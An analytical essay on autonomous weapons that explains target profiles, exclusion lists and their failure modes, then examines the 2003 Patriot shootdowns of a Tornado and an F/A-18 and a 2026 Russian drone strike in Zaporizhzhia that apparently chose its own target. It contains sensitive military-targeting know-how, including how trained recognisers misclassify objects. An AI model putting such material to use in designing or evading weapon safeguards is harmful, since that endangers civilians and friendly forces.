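# Restricted target sets in autonomous weapons, and whether exclusions can survive self-modification

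## Target profiles, exclusions and the ways a weapon can change

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the Phalanx as perhaps the best-known example. It is a radar-guided gun, in service since 1980, that searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires without a command from its operator. People supply a description of what to shoot at beforehand, and the weapon attacks whatever fits that description.

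People who build, buy or regulate these weapons often want to restrict that description. A commander may want a drone that attacks only tanks, never attacks an ambulance, or stays idle outside a certain valley. Such restrictions are easy to state, but it is much harder to know whether anyone can rely on them. The software may misjudge what its sensors pick up. It may also change after the restriction is added, because it learns during use, developers retrain it or, in principle, it rewrites itself.

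### Autonomous weapons and target profiles

The definition above follows *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. Under this definition, an activated weapon strikes when its sensors detect heat, shape, sound, movement or radio signals that fit a general description. The definition covers much old and simple equipment, including mines, and some loitering munitions, which are small aircraft that circle over an area until they find something to dive on. It does not cover software that only advises a commander, or a missile that locks on to a target a person has already chosen.

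People disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. Sari notes that states negotiating on the subject at the United Nations mostly treat mines as a separate matter, because a mine reacts to whatever touches it and does not choose between targets. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find the usual definition too broad for most purposes, though they use a similar one as a starting point. They object more strongly to definitions that count a weapon as autonomous only if it can alter its own internal states, because these prejudge the legal argument. Under the broader definition, which most states and organisations use, a weapon can be fully autonomous without ever changing.

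Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons (not the treaty article of the same number, which obliges states to review new weapons), makes a useful distinction between artillery and autonomous weapons. A person who fires an artillery shell chooses the time and place of the strike, whereas a person who uses an autonomous weapon chooses the kind of thing to strike, and the time and place depend on what the sensors detect. An autonomous weapon therefore needs a target profile, the set of sensor conditions under which it will apply force.

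An anti-personnel mine has one of the simplest target profiles: a weight of more than 10 kilograms on the pressure plate. An anti-vehicle mine might use the same mechanism with a threshold of 150 kilograms. The first mine was designed for enemy soldiers, but civilians, animals and vehicles also weigh more than 10 kilograms and set it off. The profile therefore differs from the target set, which is the kinds of object that people permit the weapon to attack on a given mission. Article 36 treats the profile as an approximation of what its makers intended, good in some weapons and very poor in others. An exclusion is an additional rule that forbids attacks on a class of object, in certain places or at certain times, even when the profile matches.

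### Four ways of writing a target set

A target profile can be a library of signals. The Harpy, a loitering munition from Israel Aerospace Industries, flies to an area its operators set in advance and circles there, listening for radar. It compares the signature of any emission it picks up with a stored database of hostile air-defence radars. If the signature matches, the Harpy dives on the source, but it breaks off if the radar falls silent before impact. Sari points out that this is at the conservative end of the range because the weapon matches the signal that largely defines a working hostile radar. Engineers can also read the library entry by entry. However, the weapon can find only what is in the library, and it would presumably also match a radar of the same make in neutral hands.

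A list of trained object classes works differently. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb from another Israeli manufacturer, Rafael, which says that the bomb uses deep learning to learn, before the strike, what a type of target looks like. Near the target area, it compares its camera image with what it has learned. In standard use the pilot picks the target type and assigns a target to each bomb, so the SPICE-250 does not necessarily choose its own target. Sari uses it as a model for a weapon that would, such as one sent over an area to find any self-propelled artillery there. Such a weapon relies on learned features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, and its reliability depends on how closely the two correspond. Nobody can read a trained class the way an engineer reads a table of radar frequencies. Article 36 adds that when a trained recogniser mistakes another object for a target, the two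 may share no likeness that a person would notice, which makes it hard to predict what else will match.

Limits of area and time describe no object at all. They work by controlling what the weapon can meet. A short range, a self-destruct timer, a stop command, or an instruction to search only during one leg of the flight all shrink the space and period in which a match can lead to a strike. People may also cap the number of strikes. The law makes these limits matter a great deal, because on the ICRC's reading the person who activates the weapon must make sure that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. The wider the area and the longer the mission, the staler that person's information becomes. (States have a draft rule before them at the United Nations on who may change such mission parameters.)

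The last way is a list of protected sites. Military headquarters already keep such lists. NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, puts candidate targets through several stages of checking and places them on one of three lists. The joint target list holds checked targets that await selection. The restricted target list holds valid military targets subject to restrictions. The no-strike list holds entities that forces must not attack, in many cases because an attack would break the law, and it can change during an operation. These lists guide human decisions, but a no-strike list becomes an exclusion in the sense used here once someone loads it into a weapon as coordinates. The software then compares its intended target's position with the stored positions and holds fire if they are too close. The weapon does not have to recognise a hospital, but the method depends on an accurate position, an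 up-to-date list and the hospital not moving.

### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

The Harpy's library is a permitted list, since the weapon attacks only what is on it. A no-strike list is a forbidden list. A weapon with only a permitted list spares an object that nobody thought of in advance, while a weapon with only a forbidden list attacks it.

A permitted list fails when a protected object resembles a permitted one. The ICRC warns that if a profile is written for ordinary utility trucks driven by soldiers, similar trucks full of fleeing civilians may well trigger the same weapon. Article 36 describes a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. A commander may launch it at armoured vehicles, but every car in the area with a warm engine also fits the profile.

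A forbidden list fails when it omits a protected object, or when the weapon does not recognise one that is listed. Ambulances are the standard example in the diplomatic debate, and they are difficult because many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances in a war. Some carry a red cross that dust or darkness hides from a camera, and some carry no marking.

A designer can combine the two by writing a permitted list and then adding exceptions, so that the weapon attacks objects of type X unless an object of type Y or Z is nearby. In theory this can only help, because an exception can remove strikes but not add them if everything else stays the same.

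Article 36 is still sceptical, mostly for reasons that concern people. Under the law, an attacker must presume, in case of doubt, that an object is civilian. A list of recognisable protected things works against that presumption, because it puts the burden on civilians to resemble something on the list. If it becomes known that a red cross stops certain weapons from attacking, the emblem may become less effective as protection, presumably because fighters would start painting it on their trucks. The commander also has to understand two sets of profiles, with errors in both. A commander who trusts the exclusions may launch the weapon in places, or in numbers, that would otherwise seem too dangerous.

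The objection about the presumption of civilian status seems weaker than the rest when the exceptions are added to a narrow permitted list, because an unknown object is still safe by default. It regains its force once somebody uses the exceptions to justify widening that list. Article 36 proposes a remedy that fits this problem: operators should estimate the harm an attack may do to civilians as though the exceptions did not work, and treat any lives the exceptions save as a bonus. The organisation also accepts that some exclusions are manageable, such as one that makes a ship's missile defence stop firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. The surroundings there are fairly controlled, and a protected object can appear in only a few ways.

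### Legal categories and what sensors can show

An exclusion for "civilian objects" would be the most valuable one, but nobody can write it directly, because the law defines civilian objects as everything that is not a military objective. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

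An object can be a military objective by its nature, location, use or purpose, and only its nature tends to stay the same. Tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars are military objectives by nature because they are military in themselves. The other three criteria depend on circumstances. A hill may qualify by its location, a hotel by its use while troops sleep in it, and a bridge by its purpose when enemy forces are about to cross it. A civilian van that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it does so, but its outline, engine heat and number plate stay the same throughout. A camera or radar records an object's physical properties, whereas the object's legal status depends on who is using it, for what and until when.

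The same difficulty is more acute when the targets are people. The ICRC observes that a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it to a sensor, and that a fighter can change from lawful target to protected person within seconds. It therefore wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and limits all others to military objectives by nature. That limit reduces the recognition problem but does not remove it, because a class may be lawful to attack while the object in view does not belong to it. Sari gives the example of mobile rocket launchers, which are military by nature as a class, though knowing this does not help determine whether a particular object is a launcher or a lorry.

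Lawyers disagree about whether a description of a class of targets is specific enough to satisfy the laws of war. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) drew on a workshop of 27 legal experts held by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in November 2022. The participants broadly agreed that some rules of war require judgements in context that nobody can translate into technical indicators. The wider debate was split on the rule that an attack must aim at a "specific military objective". Some read the phrase as allowing a class of targets. Others hold that, for autonomous weapons, it must mean one particular target. On that reading, a weapon sent out with only a class description could hardly comply.

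In a related dispute over timing, the ICRC wants the commander to settle the lawfulness of every possible strike before switching the weapon on. Sari replies that the duty to verify a target applies to each individual object, so no one can complete it while the object is still unknown. If he is right, part of the duty must be carried out at the recognition step, where the system determines whether an object belongs to the class a rule names. An error there would then be both a technical fault and a failure in part of the verification the law requires.

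### How a good recogniser gives bad matches

Suppose an area holds 1,000 objects that a weapon might examine, and 10 of them are tanks. The weapon's recogniser detects 90% of the tanks and wrongly flags only 1% of the other objects.

The recogniser finds 9 of the 10 tanks and wrongly flags 1% of the other 990 objects, or about 10. The weapon thus has about 19 matches, and slightly more than half of them are wrong. The recogniser meets its specification, but tanks are so rare here that a 1% error rate on the other objects produces about as many matches as a 90% success rate on the tanks.

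The same recogniser, with no change to its software, does far better elsewhere. In an area with 100 tanks among 1,000 objects, it would find 90 of the tanks and wrongly flag 9 other objects, so only one match in eleven would be wrong. This is why limits on area and time matter so much in practice, and why a single accuracy figure for a weapon means little without knowing where it will fly. Article 36 notes that a weapon's chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are around. Repeated strikes add to the problem, because a weapon that can strike once makes at most one mistake, while one that can strike nineteen times in the first area could make about ten.

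Suppose the designer adds an exclusion, a second check that recognises civilian vehicles, stops eight in ten of the false matches, and never blocks a real tank. Wrong matches fall from about 10 to 2, while right ones stay at 9. But the figure of eight in ten assumes that the second check makes its errors independently of the first. If both checks use the same camera and the same trained network, the second is likely to miss the same lorries that the first misclassified as tanks.

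These numbers are invented, and real error rates vary. The ICRC lists time of day, weather and enemy countermeasures among the things that may alter a sensor's performance, and an enemy has every reason to degrade it. Trained recognisers may therefore err more often in combat than they did on the test range.

### Four routes of change

The discussion so far covers a weapon that stays as it was built. A weapon can also change in four ways, which differ in who makes the change and whether anyone can inspect the result before the next strike.

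A weapon's software may learn during a mission, adjusting its own parameters in response to what it encounters. It may then classify an object differently in the third hour than it did in the first. Lawyers worry most about this case. Lundgren and Wood argue that fielding such a weapon would be unlawful for two reasons. States must review new weapons before using them, and tests cannot verify behaviour the weapon has not yet learned. It may also be impossible to direct an unpredictable weapon at a specific military objective. The ICRC takes a similar but more cautious view, and Article 36 proposes banning any target profile that changes during use.

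The argument is strong where the change affects what the weapon will attack. But Lundgren and Wood direct it against any weapon able to change its own "internal states". Taken literally, this would include a missile that updates its estimate of where a moving target is, even though that update does not change the target set.

Developers may also retrain the software between missions, for instance to add a new model of enemy vehicle. People then have time to test the result, and Article 36 accepts changes between uses if someone has approved the new profile and the commander understands it. The danger is less visible because one trained network usually handles many classes at once. Training it to recognise one class better can unintentionally change how it classifies others, including the protected ones.

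Some software can also edit its own code or settings. It might lower the certainty it requires before a strike, rewrite a rule, or build a new target profile from what it has observed. Unlike learning, which adjusts numbers inside a recogniser, this kind of change can alter the rule that uses the recogniser's output. Sari sees a difficulty even when a weapon only adjusts the features or thresholds that define its targets, because it becomes unclear whether the weapon is still applying the legal judgement that people made in advance or is making a new one.

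States generally accept that a significant change to a weapon calls for a fresh review. Article 36 also foresees that a state could try to avoid one by arguing that its first review had already approved the weapon's capacity to change itself, so nothing new has happened. Article 36 thinks accepting this argument would defeat the purpose of reviews.

Finally, people may alter the weapon. Many alterations are legitimate, as when operators load new target types or headquarters updates a no-strike list. Rafael has said that the customer's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the SPICE-250 may switch to another target if it fails to find its original one. Other alterations are hostile, as when an enemy breaks into the software. Spoofing, which means feeding a weapon false signals, is a related form of attack, but it leaves the weapon's rules and recogniser unchanged.

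Self-modification means any change that a system makes to its own parameters, rules or code, whether by learning in use or by editing itself. Retraining and other changes made by people are not self-modification, but they can also remove an exclusion, as when a technician deletes one by mistake.

### Three questions about reliability

The reliability of an exclusion depends on whether the rule is right, whether the weapon recognises what the rule is about, and whether the rule stays in force. According to the ICRC, a weapon's performance depends on how well the target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, the accuracy of the sensor, the reliability of the software that acts on the sensor's data, and the accuracy of the strike itself. These factors roughly correspond to the first two conditions.

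A rule can be wrong from the start, as when a no-strike list omits a clinic. It can also become wrong while the weapon stays the same. An enemy headquarters is a lawful target until the unit moves out, so a profile or a set of coordinates that was correct in the morning may describe an empty school by the afternoon. Shorter missions and more recent information do more to prevent this second kind of error than better software, which does little.

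The base-rate arithmetic applies to recognition, which can fail even when the rule is sound. Self-modification makes it urgent to ask whether a rule stays in force. The obvious engineering answer is to hard-code the rule, fixing it in program or hardware before use so that training cannot change it. This works only as far as the rule is self-contained. Suppose a hard-coded rule forbids firing on anything the recogniser labels an ambulance. The recogniser is a trained network, and after an update it labels a certain ambulance "truck". The rule is unchanged and still runs before every shot, but it does not apply to that ambulance, so the weapon attacks it.

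Exclusions defined by location avoid this failure. A rule against firing within 500 metres of a stored position uses no trained recogniser, so retraining cannot weaken it. But the rule relies on position data for the weapon and its target, which an enemy can corrupt by spoofing satellite navigation, without changing the weapon's software.

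## How fixed rules led Patriot batteries to shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003

An exclusion can also fail in a weapon whose software never changes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Patriot's software applied criteria that people had programmed into it and used a coded radio check to exclude friendly aircraft. The two losses are a useful baseline because neither learning nor self-modification can explain them.

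### How Patriot told friend from enemy

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. The radar tracks objects in its part of the sky, and the software classifies each one as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar emissions, so a crew that sees one approaching has reason to think it is aimed at them.

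*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Patriot, describes the system's two operating modes. Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an early 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more traffic and tracks are more ambiguous, and the Army instructed crews not to use automatic mode when it first fielded Patriot in 1984. Crews began using automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for people to handle each step.

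Patriot identified hostile missiles mostly by their movement. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a public summary of the British inquiry, the software used flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF). In IFF, a ground station or aircraft sends a radio challenge, and a transponder on the aircraft being challenged answers with a code. IFF has five modes, including Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, and Mode 4, which is encrypted.

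A correct IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply may mean that the aircraft is an enemy, that its transponder is broken, or that the system challenging it lacks the right codes. Like the lists of protected things that Article 36 criticises, an exclusion based on IFF puts the burden on those it is meant to protect, because friendly pilots have to keep proving what they are with equipment that may fail.

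A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), an independent committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that Patriot had no assigned air-defence role in Iraq. Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Aircraft were not supposed to be targets, but a limit on the target set protects an aircraft only while the software labels it an aircraft.

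### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The ground crew had checked its Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure that the cockpit instruments might not show.

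A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's display showed the symbol for one coming straight at them. They challenged the track and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed.

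The crew also knew little about what else was in the sky. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. (The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning only that the battery was working on its own.) This may be why nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry lists the missing codes as a contributory factor, but their effect is hard to judge. A power failure in the transponder would presumably have disabled Mode 1 as well.

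Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) relayed an early claim that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft re-entering Kuwait. The inquiry found that the crew had followed the published speeds and heights, and that they might have flown a different route if the people who wrote those procedures had considered where the Patriots were.

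US Central Command, which ran the American side of the war, emphasized the transponder. It concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it also blamed the rules, which it considered too weak to stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft.

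An exclusion depends on a sound rule, correct recognition and the rule staying in force. The first two clearly failed here. The programmed criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and investigators thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. Recognition failed because the transponder did not respond. Whether the third condition failed is less clear. The Mode 4 check remained in force and ran as designed. The Mode 1 check was never in force at this battery because nobody had supplied the codes, which shows that an exclusion can be missing from a weapon without anyone having removed it.

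### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders added a manual safeguard. Hawley recounts that batteries left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until somebody returned it to ready.

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala in central Iraq, on their way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts what happened next, based on Central Command's summary. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the fighting, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. According to the summary, the matching reports left everyone "increasingly confident". The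 command centre ordered a launch, and Patriot missiles shot down the jet, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley instead attributes the alarm to electromagnetic interference, which produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at the command centre then ordered the launchers to ready, intending only that the batteries prepare. Because they were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor uses its own seeker for the last part of its flight, and with no ballistic missile to find, it homed in on the F/A-18.

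Two other reports fit Hawley's account. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the official summary, which describes an order to bring the battery "to launch status" that broke standard procedures. A 2004 press article in the AI Incident Database quotes a journalist who had been with Patriot units and said their screens showed incoming missiles that did not exist and labelled friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles. The official summary does not explain the misidentification. Hawley does, but the cause he gives still rests largely on his word.

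On either account, the Patriot system misidentified what it was tracking. If interference was to blame, it may have affected both radars, so the second battery's report may not have been the independent confirmation it appeared to be. In Hawley's version, IFF would have helped little, because a false track has no transponder to answer a challenge. The rule was also badly designed, because an order to get ready was in effect an order to fire. Someone later switched off the new safeguard, apparently without realising he had done so.

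### 41,000 flights and nine missiles

The Defense Science Board task force reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,000 sorties for each missile engaged. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, the task force estimated that there could have been millions of observations of friendly aircraft.

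The Patriots engaged only eleven objects, and two of them were friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were wrong. The error rate per observation looks excellent by comparison. Even if there were only one million observations, two wrongful shootdowns would amount to one error in 500,000. This is the same base-rate problem as in the earlier tank example, but with a far greater imbalance.

The task force identified three shortfalls. First, Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Second, air-defence systems shared and matched their data much less well than people assumed, so a battery could be left to rely largely on its own data. Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews who had learned to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not the very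 different conditions in Iraq in 2003.

### What changed afterwards

Most of the changes on public record concerned the crew's role. After the second loss, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, and Hawley thinks the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, which he attributes to luck. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when he wrote in 2017.

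The Army later added oversight to its engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training and taught crews to question the software's classifications. Hawley considers these changes inadequate. Training is not much longer than before, operators move to other jobs before they become proficient, and similar errors still occur in tests when something unexpected happens. He thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He also doubts that people can watch a system that is nearly always right and intervene within seconds when it is wrong.

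Other proposals dealt with identification. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete a live IFF check after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of failure. Either measure might have saved ZG710, because its crew did not know they needed to use the existing procedures for flying without IFF. The task force wanted repairs to Mode 4 and safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor excludes aircraft by location, so it would protect one with a dead transponder as long as the aircraft stayed inside.

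It is unclear whether anyone narrowed the target profile. The British inquiry had called the criteria too broad, but neither its published recommendations nor Hawley's list of later changes mentions new criteria. The task force called for changes to Patriot's software to give operators more control. Much of the detail is secret, including the task force's full report, so the Army may have tightened the criteria without saying so.

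### The price of narrower criteria

On radar, a descending jet can resemble an anti-radiation missile, so any missile profile may include some jets or exclude some missiles. Narrowing the profile reduces the first error but increases the second, which is a reason not to narrow it too readily.

Suppose a broad profile matches every hostile missile and one in 20,000 friendly flights, while a narrower one matches 90% of missiles and one in 40,000 friendly flights. These rates are invented. With the 2003 traffic of 41,000 flights and nine missiles, using the narrower profile would spare about one aircraft and let about one missile through, so the choice would depend on what that missile was going to hit. In a mass attack of 900 missiles, with only 410 friendly flights, using the narrower profile would let 90 missiles through and have about a 1% chance of sparing an aircraft.

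The British inquiry's remedy partly avoids this trade-off. Removing missiles that Iraq did not own from the criteria does not reduce protection, as long as the intelligence about Iraq's arsenal is right. But somebody would have to revise the criteria for each new enemy, and a mistake could get a crew killed.

Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that defending against a mass attack requires a high level of automation because the attack could overwhelm human operators. The 2003 record against ballistic missiles also supports the system. The task force counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of those missiles did any damage. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot units also held fire on six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were predicted to land. This restriction was based on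 location and did not require telling friend from enemy.

Patriots also missed threats in the same war. *Patriots hold your applause* (2003) cites Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who found that Patriots could not handle Iraqi cruise missiles flying close to the ground. Broader criteria would probably not have helped, because the radar has to detect an object before the software can classify it.

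Exclusions involve a similar trade-off, because the more readily defenders accept an object as friendly, the easier it is for an enemy to get through. In January 2024 a drone killed US troops at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Preliminary reports suggested that the defenders may have mistaken it for a returning American drone (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). That December the cruiser USS Gettysburg made the opposite mistake when it fired at two American jets and hit one. The Navy had taken a friendly contact for an incoming anti-ship missile, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

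Both errors occurred in Kuwait early in the 2026 war with Iran. An Army inquiry concluded that an Iranian drone evaded US defences and killed six American soldiers, according to an official quoted in MPR News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (2026). Shortly after that attack, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E jets, whose crews all survived. A Patriot was suspected at first, but ThePrint's *Not Patriot air defence system but Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down 3 American* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired the missiles. If so, giving the decision to a person instead of software with a fixed profile does not eliminate this kind of error.

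Janes (2026) reported that in May 2026 the United States approved the sale to Kuwait of 24 IFF encryption devices and a command system that links air-defence units into a network. Such equipment gives defenders more information about each track, so it could reduce both attacks on friendly aircraft and failures to engage hostile targets, whereas changing the threshold for treating a track as hostile cannot reduce both at once.

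## The drone that chose its target in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Its target set appears to have been a category that a neural network had learned from examples. Someone who inspects the software can read the name of such a category but cannot see which objects will match it. By contrast, engineers wrote Patriot's criteria as explicit conditions, so investigators could work out afterwards why its software had labelled a Tornado as a missile.

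The New York Times published its investigation of the strike on 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news outlet, attributes the findings to Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who examined wreckage. Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone selected its own target (Outlook India, 2026).

### The attack

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft that explodes on impact. An operator normally steers it by a radio signal, which Ukrainian forces can detect or jam. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes a newer version with a camera, an onboard computer and no control antenna. Three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia had begun using this version in large numbers over Zaporizhzhia. When he described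 an earlier Molniya without an antenna, he had said only that full autonomy might come soon (Levytska, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, 2026).

Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* summarises the New York Times' reconstruction of the attack. Operators launched the drone and about five others towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. None of the drones transmitted a radio signal, and nobody had designated a specific object for this one to hit. As it approached, its software selected something at the station, most likely the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed and blew up against the wall of an apartment block, where people had taken cover. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, Roman Karpiy, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19 and studying accounting, all died of their injuries.

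The regional administration's account from the same day differs slightly. According to RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026), the administration reported a strike on the station's grounds that damaged cars, killed two people and wounded nine, including an eight-year-old boy. It did not mention a miss. Both accounts can be true if the building stood right beside the station, where Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* places it.

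### What investigators read and what they inferred

Investigators found cameras on the drone but no antennas for contact with an operator. The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering it by radio, but much weaker evidence that its software selected a target. As Rzeczpospolita notes, a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route to a fixed point.

The evidence that the drone chose its target therefore comes mostly from a small Nvidia computer of a kind sold to students and hobbyists. Ukrainian officials said its contents were not encrypted, so specialists could open them. They found images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course, and code that indicated which kinds of object, including propane tanks, the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

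Investigators read those things directly, but they inferred that this software was in control on 6 July and that it was aiming at the propane tanks. The code lists what the drone can attack but doesn't record which target it chose. A flight log showing the software's matches in the seconds before the dive would be much stronger evidence, but none of the published accounts mentions one.

It is also unclear which drone's computer the specialists opened. Meduza says it came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider, another independent Russian outlet, reports that the computers came from the wreckage of other drones. The New York Times journalists saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and Meduza notes that their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. If the code came from another drone, the conclusion depends on both having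 carried the same software. That seems likely for drones of the same model flying over the same city in the same summer, but less certain if Russia was still testing the software, as Ukraine says it had been since May, because different drones could have carried different versions.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita reported that she made this conditional on the findings being confirmed, but several other reports omit the condition.

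### How much people had already decided

The operators chose the petrol station, and the software apparently chose which object there to strike. That makes the drone an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, since the operators did not pick the specific object or the exact moment of the strike. But they left little for the software to decide. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military uses of AI, distinguishes weapons that make a final selection within limits people have already set from weapons that search a large area for targets. The Zaporizhzhia drone, as described, is of the first kind.

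Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports analysts' concern that such weapons leave machines to interpret the laws of war, but nothing published about this drone suggests that its software did so. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described it to the newspaper as a pre-programmed tool, trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. If he is right, people decided before the launch what the drone should attack, and the software only had to find it. There is no report that the drone learned or changed during its flight.

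The limit on area was less solid than it may look. An exclusion based on stored coordinates normally avoids recognition errors. But according to Beskrestnov in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), this kind of Molniya has no satellite navigation and navigates by camera. It can locate itself only as well as it can match the ground below to stored images. Smoke or fog could disrupt both this matching and target recognition, so a coordinate-based exclusion would be a less independent safeguard here than in a weapon that gets its position some other way.

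### A target set stored as numbers

Anyone who knows that the anti-vehicle mine triggers at 150 kilograms can tell that a 140-kilogram load should not set it off, but no comparable check can tell them whether a trained recogniser will classify an object as a "propane tank".

Such a recogniser receives an image as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. It multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers, using other numbers called weights, and produces a score for each class it has been trained on. During training, a program gradually adjusts the weights until the scores mostly agree with the labels on example images. In use, a short piece of ordinary code compares the score with a threshold. If *s*(*x*) is the score for "propane tank" on image *x*, and *t* is the threshold, the weapon's target profile is every image for which *s*(*x*) is at least *t*.

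The code contains the name of the class and the value of *t*, but the weights, possibly millions of them, define the boundary of the class. No line of code states that a tank must be a cylinder, or white, or standing near a pump. Specialists who found propane tanks named in the drone's code learned what its makers wanted it to attack. To predict its actual targets, they would have to run the recogniser on many images, and even then they would know its behaviour only on those images and, with less confidence, on similar ones.

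A network can classify an object as a target even when the object belongs to none of the classes it was trained to recognise. In an invented example, a network is trained on propane tanks, lorries and empty ground, and its camera picks up a water tank behind a clinic. The network gives raw scores of 4 for propane tank, 1 for lorry and 0 for empty ground. One common method turns raw scores into percentages by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. This gives about 94% for propane tank, 5% for lorry and 2% for empty ground, so a weapon with a 90% threshold for propane tanks would attack the water tank. Real networks that use this method have the same weakness, because the percentages compare only the trained classes and must add up to 100 even when the object belongs to none of them. Designers can add a class for everything else, but that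 class needs examples too, and they cannot collect examples of everything.

This weakens the main advantage of a permitted list, which is that it spares anything its makers did not think of. The Harpy's library of radar signals comes close to doing this, because a signal outside the stored ranges does not match. A trained class spares unfamiliar objects only if the network happens to give them low scores. An exclusion that relies on a trained class has the same uncertain boundary, and further training for another purpose can move it.

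### Scenes unlike the training images

Training rewards a network for classifying its training examples correctly, whichever features it uses. If most of the tanks in those examples stand on pale concrete in daylight, the network may come to rely partly on the concrete and the light. It will then do well on a test with similar pictures and worse on a tank in wet grass at dusk. It may also give a high score to some other object on pale concrete.

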